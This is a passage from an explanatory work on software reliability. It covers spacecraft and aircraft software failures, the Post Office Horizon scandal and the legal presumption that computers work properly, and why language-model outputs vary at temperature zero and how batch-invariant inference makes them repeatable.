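The fourth case was a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War. Its computer measured time from the last restart, and a rounding error in converting that time grew the longer the computer ran. After about 100 hours, the error was 0.34 seconds. A Scud missile travels about 570 metres in that time, so the battery searched for it in the wrong place. The missile hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. Four days earlier, the Patriot project office had warned users about running the system for very long periods but had not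 said how long was too long. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

A reboot would have reset the clock and removed the accumulated error. The program was deterministic, but its stored state kept changing, so a short test could not show what it would do after four days. *The nature of the times to flight software failure during space missions* (Alonso, Grottke and colleagues, 2012) includes planned restarts among the remedies for faults that are hard to remove before a mission.

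### Where people helped

Crews rescued several early missions. When Gemini 3 returned to Earth in 1965, the capsule produced less lift than wind-tunnel tests had predicted. The crew compensated by hand, which reduced the error, but they still landed 84 kilometres short. In earlier slides, Prokop attributed the error to planning software that ignored the Earth's rotation. On Apollo 10 in 1969, a switch in the wrong position made the lunar module's guidance system look for the command module, and the lander began to tumble. The commander took manual control and steadied it.

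On its first orbital test flight in 2019, Boeing's Starliner capsule wasted fuel because its timer was wrong by nearly 11 hours, and it could not reach the International Space Station. While investigating the timer, engineers on the ground found other errors that would probably have destroyed the capsule on its return. They sent it commands that avoided those errors, and it landed safely.

In the cases above, people had time to act and a way to overrule or correct the software. But people had too little time on Ariane 5, which broke up a little over two seconds after its inertial units failed. Mars Polar Lander shut down its engines while still above the surface in 1999, and controllers could not have intervened because a radio signal from Mars takes minutes to reach Earth.

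A person on board also needs to know what the software is doing. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, so the software pushed it down. Pilots had generally received no information about this behaviour, and nobody had trained them to respond to it. The software did the same thing on both flights, and 346 people died. When a Tu-204 airliner landed in Russia in 2012, the pilots didn't realise that its thrust reversers had failed to deploy. They moved the controls to maximum reverse, which increased the forward thrust instead, and five of the eight crew members died.

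People can also introduce errors, as they did in the six incidents that began with a command. In 1988, a technician left a single character out of a command to the Soviet probe Phobos 1. The computer that was supposed to check every command before transmission was out of order, and he sent the command anyway, against the rules. The probe switched off the thrusters that kept it facing the Sun, and its batteries ran down.

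Some errors are too small for anyone to notice during a flight. Before a Space Shuttle mission in 2001, engineers tried to correct for a biased pressure sensor in the main engines, but adjusted a number in the software in the wrong direction. The engines slightly underperformed on three flights in a row. Analysts noticed the discrepancy in the data from the first flight, but found the cause only after the third. Their review was closer to a sampling audit than an output check, and it worked because the error was small enough to leave time for it.

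### Monitors that don't need a person

According to Prokop's slides, most current space systems rely on people to notice wrong output. She recommends choosing protection based on how soon a failure would do harm. In a quiet part of a mission, ground staff may have time to diagnose a fault and send new software. During launch, docking or re-entry they may not, so a backup might have to take over automatically. NASA has drawn similar lessons from the study, and now recommends looking for wrong behaviour as well as crashes, and relying less on reboots.

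One way to do this is runtime verification, which Weiss and colleagues describe. A separate monitor receives information from the running program and continuously checks its behaviour against written rules, without having to calculate the right output. For a Mars lander, one rule might be that the engines must not stop while the radar still shows the ground far below. Such a check covers less than a mathematical proof, but it can catch both reproducible and elusive bugs while the system is in use.

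The monitor needs information that the fault hasn't corrupted. In 2016, Japan's Hitomi space telescope miscalculated its orientation and fired its thrusters in a way that made it spin faster. Its fail-safe for stopping a spin also used the wrong orientation and didn't work. Ground staff then sent a faulty command that made the spin worse.

A system also needs a safe fallback. Even if Ariane 5's main computer had rejected the diagnostic data as invalid, it would have had no working inertial unit to guide it. Lions therefore recommended that such units never stop sending their best estimates. Soyuz TMA-1 had a fallback in 2003. When part of its guidance system produced undefined readings, the capsule switched from that system to a simpler, steeper descent. It landed about 400 kilometres short, but the crew survived.

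Prokop asks what happens if the monitor itself is wrong. The harm from an unnecessary stop depends on when it happens. In 2017, a SpaceX Dragon capsule detected an error in its navigation data and broke off its approach to the International Space Station, then docked a day later. A rocket that has just left the ground can't stop and try again the next day, so a false alarm then could destroy a vehicle that was working properly.

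## The Post Office Horizon accounts and the legal presumption that computers work

An error in a set of accounts is less obvious than the explosion of Ariane 5, and someone may have a reason to insist that the wrong figure is right. Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 people based on figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Most of the accused ran or worked in local post offices where the till held less cash than Horizon had recorded. Some went to prison, and many others paid the Post Office money they did not owe. In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of passing a law to quash hundreds of the convictions.

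These people had checked the software's output. They noticed that the figures were wrong and reported it, and the Post Office believed the software.

### Who could see inside Horizon

Most British post offices are small businesses run by subpostmasters, who sell stamps, pay out benefits and take bill payments on the Post Office's behalf. The Horizon computer system recorded these transactions and kept each branch's accounts. ICL, which Fujitsu later absorbed, designed and ran it. The first version, now called Legacy Horizon, began reaching branches in late 1999, and an online version replaced it in 2010.

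Alan Bates and other subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled on how well the Horizon software had worked. His *Bates v Post Office* ruling, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), also describes who held the evidence. Fujitsu had the code and two sets of internal records: Peaks, which logged individual faults, and known error logs, which described recurring problems and how support staff should handle them.

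The Post Office could see most transaction data, but it relied on Fujitsu to say whether a bug had caused a shortfall. It also had to ask Fujitsu for the full audit data, and Fujitsu had a scale of charges for these requests. Subpostmasters could see much less. They had summary reports and a list of transactions, which they could print on a till roll. The list stayed available for 42 days, later 60. One Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long a single day's roll would be at a busy branch.

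Even the audit data was incomplete. Anne Chambers, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that Fujitsu had never captured every keystroke, although Fraser had understood the data to include the keys that staff pressed. Without a complete record of keystrokes, an investigator might have been unable to tell whether a clerk had entered something twice or the software had duplicated it.

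### Callendar Square

In Legacy Horizon, the counters in a branch exchanged messages so that each had an up-to-date copy of the records. They used Riposte, a program made by another company, Escher. Riposte sometimes locked up, and the affected counter stopped recording messages, often with no obvious sign to the user.

Suppose a clerk transfers £1,000 from one till to another, and a colleague accepts the transfer on her counter. A second counter has locked up and still lists the transfer as waiting, so someone accepts it there too. Horizon now records an extra £2,000 in the receiving till, but only £1,000 has arrived, so the branch appears to have lost £1,000.

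Horizon used double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction as two entries that cancel out, so an error in one entry leaves the totals unbalanced. This did not catch the duplicate, because the second acceptance was a complete transaction with its own two matching entries. Horizon's balancing process relied on the assumption that if no transfers were waiting, all the transfers must cancel out.

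Fujitsu's internal note *Callendar Square / Falkirk* (2019) traces the fault to 2000. Support staff were supposed to watch for a flood of error messages, phone the branch and advise a restart. The fault takes its name from a branch in Falkirk, Scotland, which had trouble twice in September 2005. In their *Second joint statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden*, the two sides' computer experts reported that an investigation that year found 30 affected branches.

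Fujitsu could not reliably reproduce the fault, which makes it an elusive bug, and Escher generally refused to look at defects that nobody could reproduce. Other faults were also hard to reproduce. In June 2005, according to a log published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a developer spent several days trying to recreate one in which a message failed to reach the counter software. His test program generated tens of thousands of transactions, but he saw the problem only once. He wrote that Escher would want a way to recreate it and that his own team could do little without one.

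A supplier has practical reasons for such a policy, but it left the cost of the fault with the subpostmasters.

Retrying a failed operation often gets around an elusive bug, but it is safe only if the first attempt had no lasting effect. In Horizon, retrying could cause the loss. When a counter locked up, staff sometimes thought that transactions had gone missing and entered them again on another counter. After a restart, both versions appeared in the accounts.

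Escher supplied a fix in 2006, and the Post Office argued that the problem ended then. In *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the judge found that the problem's effects continued until 2010, when Horizon stopped using Riposte. He quoted a February 2006 email in which Chambers wrote that the problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". As far as he could tell, nobody had told subpostmasters this.

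The bug came up in 2010 at the trial of Seema Misra, who ran the branch at West Byfleet in Surrey. The Fujitsu engineer who wrote the note had summarised the bug at the time and considered it irrelevant for three reasons. The branch did not make the kind of transfer that went wrong, its event logs showed no flood of errors, and the disputed accounts dated from after the 2006 fix. Misra went to prison, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Rereading the records in 2019, the engineer realised the problem went back to 2000 and found a case from 2010 that the fix should have prevented. This undermined the third reason, but the first two may still be sound, so this particular bug may not have affected her branch. In 2010, however, the engineer had only looked at one fault log and talked to Chambers, and the defence had no means of investigating more thoroughly.

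### Dalmellington

In October 2015, a subpostmistress sent £8,000 from her main branch to a part-time one at Dalmellington in Scotland. When she recorded its arrival, Horizon entered the £8,000 four times, so the part-time branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

The Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins worked out what had happened in *Duplicate Remittances* (Jenkins, 2015). The fault needed these steps, all on the same terminal:

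1. A user logs on, and Horizon asks for a task left over from the day before, such as declaring how much cash is in the till.
2. The user starts the task but leaves it unfinished, and after 15 minutes the terminal locks.
3. Another user forces a logout, or Horizon does so after a further 59 minutes. The unfinished task stays on an internal list.
4. Someone logs on again later that day and, before doing anything else, records a delivery of cash by hand.
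5. Horizon prints a receipt and asks the user to press Enter to finish. But it finds the old task on its list, concludes that the delivery is unfinished and records the cash again.

Each further press of Enter added £8,000. Jenkins called the fault "easily repeatable" and said it was not intermittent. He thought it had probably existed since the online version began in 2010.

Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 possible cases from 2010 to 2015, 65 of them in the first year. Only one had led to a call that reached its specialist support team. The Post Office or the branches had corrected 108 of them at the time, apparently without realising that the software was at fault. In emails collected as *Outreach rems* (Chambers, 2015), Chambers mentions two branches that received corrections for supposedly mistyping the amount. The corrections repaired the accounts but also hid the bug,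 because each one was recorded as a clerk's mistake.

The Post Office's barrister argued at the trial that an outsider could not distinguish this bug from a person entering the money twice. He meant this to support the Post Office's case, but Fraser thought it helped the subpostmasters because it meant a software error could look like a human one.

The subpostmistress at Dalmellington noticed the error at once and reported it the same day. The Post Office helpline told her that the problem was technical, so she called the computer help desk, which eventually told her to phone the helpline. By 12 October, the helpline had ruled out user error, according to Fujitsu's *Peak Incident Management System, Call reference PC0246997* (2015). Eight days later, the helpline and Fujitsu were still each saying that the other should correct her accounts. A Fujitsu manager suggested warning subpostmasters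 not to press Enter several times. Chambers replied that this was unrealistic, because the screen told them to press it.

Fujitsu fixed the fault in January 2016. Fraser found no evidence that any subpostmaster had ended up paying for it. This outcome was much better than many other people's, but it depended on somebody noticing each error and agreeing to correct it.

### A fault that came back every year

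Another bug involved the suspense account, where a branch holds unexplained differences until it settles them. After a change to how Horizon archived data, the software failed to delete some records from late 2010 from a table. Horizon reuses its accounting period numbers each year, so when the same period came round in 2011, it added the old records to the new accounts.

Jenkins later counted 14 affected branches. One appeared to have lost £9,799.88 and another to have gained £3,100. The two branches with the largest errors told the Post Office, which cancelled the amounts but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate. The errors returned in the same period a year later. This time a branch's report reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, and its engineers found the cause in three days.

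The branches could see that the figure was wrong, but only Fujitsu could find out why, and for more than a year nobody asked it to investigate.

### What the judge decided

Fraser found that Legacy Horizon was "not remotely robust". The first online version, used from 2010 to 2017, was slightly better, but not good enough to justify the Post Office's confidence. The two experts agreed that the next version was relatively robust. They had seen strong evidence of between 12 and 29 Horizon bugs that caused lasting errors in branch accounts. The judge's own list, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), has 29 entries, including several that could not have affected branch accounts.

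Horizon had improved partly because people found bugs while branches were using it. Fraser therefore refused to let the Post Office use the later version's reliability as evidence about the earlier ones.

The Post Office's barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to suffer a loss from a Horizon bug. Fraser rejected this because the fault logs recorded so many possible cases. The comparison would have been misleading even if bugs had been rare. If a bug creates a false shortfall at 1 branch in 1,000 in a given month, while theft and human error create real ones at 4 in 1,000, the software has treated 99.9 per cent of branches correctly but caused a fifth of all the shortfalls. Prosecutors deal only with branches that have a shortfall, so the relevant figure is the second. Fraser separately found a material risk that Horizon had caused any given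 shortfall between 2000 and 2017.

He also ruled that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. One of Fujitsu's witnesses confirmed that an inserted transaction could look as though the subpostmaster had made it. This had been disputed until shortly before Fujitsu's witnesses gave evidence, when they accepted that a former colleague had been right.

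Everyone in Fujitsu's specialist support team had one of the most powerful types of access for many years, although internal documents said they should not have it. They used it 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day. Fujitsu kept no logs of such access before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded only when someone logged on and off, not what they did.

Remote access would be a problem even in a program with no bugs. People outside the branch could change the stored data without leaving a proper record, so nobody could later rerun Horizon on the same data and show that it produced the same result.

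### Checking without the power to contest

Subpostmasters checked Horizon more thoroughly than most people check accounting software. They declared their cash at the end of each day. Every four or five weeks they counted all their cash and stock and compared the totals with Horizon's. This checked the software's output against physical money, a highly independent standard.

But counting the cash shows only that it differs from Horizon's figure. If a subpostmaster is £2,000 short, an assistant may have stolen the money, she may have overpaid a customer, or a bug may have made Horizon's figure wrong. To find out which, she would need the fault logs and detailed transaction data, and often someone who understood the code. Fraser concluded that subpostmasters did not have the information they needed to investigate the kinds of problem recorded in Fujitsu's fault logs.

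For about two months in late 2010, a bug in Horizon hid shortfalls from users at about 60 branches. If a user cancelled one step while closing an accounting period and then carried on, the shortfall disappeared from the branch's screen with no warning message but remained in the central records.

A subpostmaster who found a difference could not record a dispute in Horizon. A Fujitsu witness said Horizon's designers had deliberately left this option out. If the shortfall was under £150, she had to put her own money in the till. If it was larger, she could instead agree to pay later, an option called settling centrally. The branch could not trade in the next period until she did one or the other. She could phone a helpline, but Horizon would not show that she had objected. Fraser wrote that nobody could criticise subpostmasters for "accepting" a figure when they had no choice.

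Horizon needed a great deal of checking by Post Office staff too. They compared its data with records from banks and other companies, and sent branches more than 100,000 corrections a year from 2006. Some of these corrections were themselves wrong, including 23 per cent of the disputed ones involving the bank Santander. The Post Office's expert relied heavily on the corrections to argue that Horizon was robust, but Fraser excluded them because they were manual work done outside the software.

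Changes to how branches recorded lottery sales suggest that better software could have replaced some of this work. Lottery terminals originally did not send their sales to Horizon. Lottery corrections came to £22.8 million in 2007 and £11.3 million in 2010, then fell below £1 million in 2012, when the Post Office automated the transfer. Since the total had already halved by 2010, automation cannot explain the whole fall. Fraser still thought the change had repaired a deficiency in Horizon and had nothing to do with careless subpostmasters.

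Senior managers had chances to look into the complaints. In July 2016, the chief executive, Paula Vennells, read a blog post about the Dalmellington bug and asked for a report addressing it point by point. Later that day, one of the managers she had written to told staff to stand down. That month, the board approved a strategy that described the Post Office's computer systems as "not fit for purpose". The same month, the Post Office's solicitors wrote to the subpostmasters' lawyers that human error or dishonesty was the most likely cause of the shortfalls.

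Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It deals mainly with the harm people suffered and their compensation. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Legacy Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept treating the system's data as always accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them. The government tracks its response to his recommendations on a public dashboard, which the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) page lists as updated in October 2026.

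### How courts came to presume that computers work

A subpostmaster who went to court faced a further difficulty, because the law presumed that computers worked properly. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had instead required anyone who relied on a computer-produced document to meet two conditions before a court in England and Wales could admit it. They had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think the document inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document.

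In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it, and Parliament did so in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. Courts then applied the common-law presumption that a machine was working properly at the relevant time unless there was evidence to the contrary. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (UK government, 2025), a call for evidence, summarises this as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it is not.

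The presumption can be rebutted. Suppose a prosecutor produces a Horizon printout that shows £10,000 missing. If the defendant can show that Horizon may have malfunctioned, the prosecutor has to prove that it was working. The Law Commission recognised that defendants might know nothing about the computer, but it expected courts to ask them for very little evidence in such cases and believed this arrangement would work fairly.

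There is a good practical case for the presumption. Computer records appear in a large share of criminal trials, from fraud to sexual offences, and in huge numbers of driving cases. Most of these records are undisputed. If prosecutors had to call an expert for each one, trials would cost more, and victims and defendants would wait longer for a verdict. Prosecutors found section 69 burdensome even in the 1990s, when they used far fewer computer records.

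The case against the presumption is about what a defendant can realistically find out. A group of specialists make this case in a briefing on the blog Bentham's Gaze, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*. They argue that the presumption fails to distinguish hardware from software, although software causes most failures. They also object to treating whether a computer was "working" as a yes-or-no question. All large programs contain bugs, and a program can handle millions of transactions correctly and still get one wrong.

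A presumption based on ordinary machines suits software badly, because software can fail in a few cases while working in most others. If a shop's scales break, they will probably weigh everything wrongly, and customers will complain. Horizon could give the right total at thousands of branches on the day it gave the wrong one at Dalmellington. The other branches' experience would have seemed to show that the computer was working properly.

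To rebut the presumption, a defendant needs evidence of a possible malfunction, but the organisation accusing her may control that evidence. She can ask for documents only if she knows roughly what exists. Many subpostmasters did not know that Fujitsu kept logs of known errors, let alone what those logs contained about Riposte.

### Disclosing known bugs

The briefing proposes a two-stage procedure that builds on work by the barrister Paul Marshall and others. It would apply only if someone had reasonable grounds to challenge computer evidence and the evidence mattered to the outcome, so courts would accept undisputed records as they do now.

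In the first stage, the party relying on the evidence would search for records that any well-run system should already have. These include lists of known bugs and what the company did about them, audit reports, the standards it followed, and evidence that it handled error reports and software changes properly. Someone with suitable authority and knowledge would have to confirm that the search was adequate. The court would order a closer examination if the records were missing, the system was badly managed or had too many bugs, or a particular error might explain the disputed figure.

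For the three Horizon bugs, the value of disclosure would have depended on when each was identified. Fujitsu had known about the Riposte fault since 2000, so disclosure would have given any subpostmaster with duplicated transactions something specific to investigate. It would have helped much less with the Dalmellington bug before October 2015 or the suspense account bug before 2013, because nobody had identified them by then. For faults like these, records of how the company handled complaints would matter more than the list of known bugs. They might have shown that the Post Office had cancelled two large errors without asking what caused them. The missing access logs would also have counted against Horizon, even if nobody could prove that someone had altered a particular branch's accounts.

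The proposal depends on an honest and competent search. Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 known error logs in September 2019, months after the Horizon trial ended, in a case with expensive lawyers on both sides. A subpostmaster with one legal-aid solicitor would have had little chance of discovering that the logs were missing. Prosecutors already had a legal duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had failed to do so. But a standard list of documents would at least make an omission easier to notice than a general duty.

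Bringing back section 69 would be simpler, but it may not have been much protection. In the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force, courts convicted people based on figures from Capture, an earlier accounting program used in some branches. An influential group has told the Post Office that there is a "clear case" that these convictions are unsafe, according to *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026). If the group is right, a general requirement to show that a computer was working did not prevent the same kind of injustice. A witness can sincerely say that a computer was working properly if nobody has found the bug yet.

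### Attempts at reform

The government ran its call for evidence from January to April 2025, asking whether the presumption was still suitable and what should replace it. Ministers wanted any new rule to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, plagiarism scores and the results of AI systems. They wanted it to exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

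This distinction would let most routine cases proceed without delay, but it is difficult to apply. A breathalyser uses software to convert a sensor's signal into a number, and a fault in that software could lead to a sober driver being convicted. Perhaps the better reason for leaving breathalysers out is that there is other evidence about their accuracy, such as regular calibration against a known sample. The subpostmasters had no comparable test of Horizon.

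Campaigners then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026, the legal charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament in support of Amendment 61, which would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. JUSTICE argued that AI and deepfakes had made the amendment more important (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). The Lords sent the bill back to the Commons with 22 amendments in March, and the two houses exchanged proposals until late April (*Victims and Courts Act 2026*, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

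The bill became law on 29 April 2026. The government's announcement, *Victims come first in new justice law*, leads with limits on the parental responsibility of serious sex offenders, more time for victims to challenge lenient sentences, and measures against criminals who refuse to attend sentencing. None of these measures changes how courts treat computer evidence.

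## Language models made to give the same answer every time

Ministers wanted a new rule on computer evidence to cover AI systems as well as accounts produced by software like Horizon. Unlike accounting software, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice. Most of this variation comes from a random step that programmers add on purpose and can remove. The rest comes mainly from the way busy servers add up numbers, and since 2025 engineers have found ways to remove that too.

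### A fixed function and a random draw

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, a computer runs the text so far through a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The numbers the network multiplies by, called parameters, come from training and normally don't change while people use the model. With exact arithmetic, the same text would therefore always produce the same scores.

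The program then turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token at random, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides each score by the temperature *T* first, so a token with score *z* has a probability proportional to

exp(*z* / *T*)

NYU's *Effect of Temperature* uses the example of a model completing the sentence "The sun is shining and the sky is". Suppose, leaving aside all other words, that the model gives "blue" a score of 3, "clear" 2 and "green" 0.

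| Temperature | blue | clear | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

A real model has many thousands of unlikely tokens to choose from, so a high temperature can produce strange results. In one of NYU's examples at temperature 2, the sky is "listening to old radio static". At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs instead take the token with the highest score, and the choice is no longer random.

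Programmers can also keep the random draw and make it repeatable. Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A model running at temperature 1 with the same seed should therefore make the same choices every time.

### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Neither a temperature of zero nor a fixed seed guarantees the same answer every time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells programmers on its *Method* page about temperature that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at zero. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its seed setting as a best effort. Microsoft says that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the server's configuration match.

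The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A computer that keeps three digits, for example, can get two different totals when it adds 1,230, 4, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 and adds a 4, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. The other two 4s are lost in the same way, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the three 4s first, it gets 12, and 1,230 plus 12 is 1,242, which it rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example in which eight numbers, added in 10,000 random orders, produced 102 different totals.

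Many engineers blamed the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the models for changing the order of addition from one run to the next. A GPU has many cores working at once, and if it adds their results in whatever order they finish, the total can vary. Thinking Machines Lab argued that this explanation is wrong for language models. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time, and the calculations a model needs to produce an answer normally combine the cores' results in a fixed order.

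The order changes because of other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch because this is much more efficient. A large batch has enough work for each core to do whole sums, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum between several cores and then adds the subtotals. One core might add 1,000 numbers from first to last when the server is busy, while four cores add 250 each when it is quiet. The two totals round differently, as they did with 1,230 and the 4s.

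Such a tiny difference usually has no effect. If "blue" scores 3 and "clear" scores 2, an error of 0.0001 won't change which is higher. But sometimes two tokens are almost tied, and then rounding determines which one scores higher. The model continues from that token, so everything after it may be different too.

The server is deterministic in the strict sense, because it would give the same answers if it received exactly the same batch of requests. But a user can't see or repeat the other requests in her batch. She is in much the same position as the payroll clerk whose pay rise vanished when a colleague saved the same record.

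### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model whose parameters anyone can download. They set the temperature to zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the physicist's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

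When one token in an answer changes, the tokens after it tend to change too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through a smaller model one at a time, then repeated them in batches under a realistic load. The two answers to a request typically began with hundreds of identical tokens, and some matched for all 512. But after the first mismatch, most had almost no further stretch in common. Long answers are therefore hard to repeat even if rounding rarely changes a token. If it changed 1 token in 1,000, independently each time, only about 37 per cent of 1,000-token answers would be identical.

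The lab made the calculations batch-invariant, meaning that each sum always follows the same order however many requests the server is handling. The hardest part was attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Programs normally split this calculation into a number of pieces that depends on how many cores are free. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead. A calculation over 1,000 earlier tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the rounding never changes. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

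Making the answers repeatable slowed the server. In a separate test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software. It took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention step. These times are from a first attempt, and the researchers hadn't put much effort into speed.

### Faster and more complete versions

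The developers of SGLang, a popular program for running language models, soon built on this work by adding a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode slowed the program by about 34 per cent on average. In one test, 50 trials had produced up to 18 different outputs, and the new mode reduced this to one. The developers also made random draws repeatable, so that repeating a request with the same seed gives the same answer even at temperatures above zero.

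Gond and colleagues objected that one user who needs a repeatable answer can slow down everyone else. With 11 requests running, SGLang normally produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use slower calculations and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative generates every answer the fast way, then recalculates the tokens of the requests that need repeatability in groups of a fixed size. If a recalculated token differs from the original, the server discards the original and everything after it, then resumes generating from that point. Checking is fast because the computer can process many existing tokens at once but must generate new ones in sequence. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

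*CoRun* (2026) describes a simpler method that pads each batch to a fixed size so that the ordinary fast calculations always add numbers in the same order. It handled between 15 and 324 per cent more work than batch-invariant software. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant calculations into its model from the start, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a minimal loss of speed. The feature is still optional elsewhere. In vLLM, another widely used program, the feature is in beta, according to the program's *Batch Invariance* page, which lists the models its developers have tested it on.

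Besides varying the size of its batches, a server may split a long prompt into pieces, or save part of a calculation and reuse it when another request begins with the same words. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that reusing saved work could change the result even in tests that ran one request at a time, so that no other user could interfere.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, defined determinism for the whole system. With a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and random seed must give identical scores, down to the last bit, whatever else the server does. They tested two deterministic settings each of vLLM and SGLang. Three of the four passed every test on a Llama model, but all four failed in every category on a Gemma model, although a mismatch in the last digits often leaves the words unchanged. Qin and colleagues' own program passed all 5,488 comparisons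 and comes with a mathematical proof. As with CompCert, the proof relies on parts it doesn't cover, including the GPU compiler.

Most people who use a closed model can't choose any of these programs, because the company runs the model on its own servers. They may also have less control than before. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used Anthropic's default temperature for Claude Opus 5 because the model rejects any temperature setting. A user on OpenAI's forum complains in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company is phasing out its seed setting. Cohere still offers one but warns that an update to the model may change the results. Closed payroll software usually gives repeatable results without any effort by the customer, but with language models, repeatable answers are easier to get from those that anyone can download than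 from closed ones.

### Audits, regression tests and bug reports

Repeatability is useful for audits. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and the customer complains. If the bank kept the prompt, the seed and the exact version of the model, an auditor can run the request again. If she gets the same text, she knows that the answer on file came from that model and that nobody altered it. Nobody could do this for the Horizon accounts, where people had changed the stored data without leaving a proper record.

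The auditor would need a similar computer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the type or number of GPUs can change a model's answers, and sometimes its accuracy. The problem is worst for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over their long chains of thought. But *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical results once researchers fixed the type of chip, the software versions, the number format and the way they divided the model between chips. A company can make an audit possible by recording these details.

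Determinism also makes regression testing easier. A company might save 10,000 prompts and run them before and after it edits the model's standing instructions. Staff then need to read only the answers that changed, whereas on an ordinary server many answers would have changed even without the edit. Developers can also reproduce a bad answer that a user reports, as the payroll vendor did with the wrong pension deduction.

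Engineers also want determinism for training models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, and small numerical differences between the program that generates the answers and the one that trains the model on them can make training unstable. One of Thinking Machines Lab's training runs collapsed partway through for this reason. A run in which both programs produced identical numbers went smoothly, but so did a run in which the lab corrected for the differences.

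### Reliably wrong

Qin and colleagues say their definition of determinism doesn't require correctness, so a system could satisfy it while producing scores different from those the model is supposed to give.

Removing the random draw does not necessarily improve accuracy. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering one question correctly and a 40 per cent chance on another, and each question has only one plausible wrong answer. With random draws at temperature 1, it gets one of the two right on average. At temperature zero, it always picks the more likely answer, so it gets the first question right and the second wrong, and its accuracy is still 50 per cent. On another pair of questions, temperature zero might do better or worse. Fixing the seed repeats a single random draw, which is no more likely to be right than any other.

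Temperature zero also removes a warning sign, because the user sees the same wrong answer every time she asks the second question. At temperature 1 the answers would differ if she asked it several times, and she might then look the matter up. A tester can get differing answers again by changing the seed, but only if the system allows it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from accuracy for this reason. If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, succeeds on a task with probability *p*, its consistency score for that task is

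(2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on this and other measures and found that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy.

### The same question in other words

A guarantee that identical inputs produce identical outputs also covers less for a language model than for payroll software. Two payroll clerks entering the same hours in a fixed box will type the same number, but people rarely type the same question in exactly the same words. A sentence with ten places where the writer could choose between two equally good words can be written in 1,024 ways, each of which is a different input.

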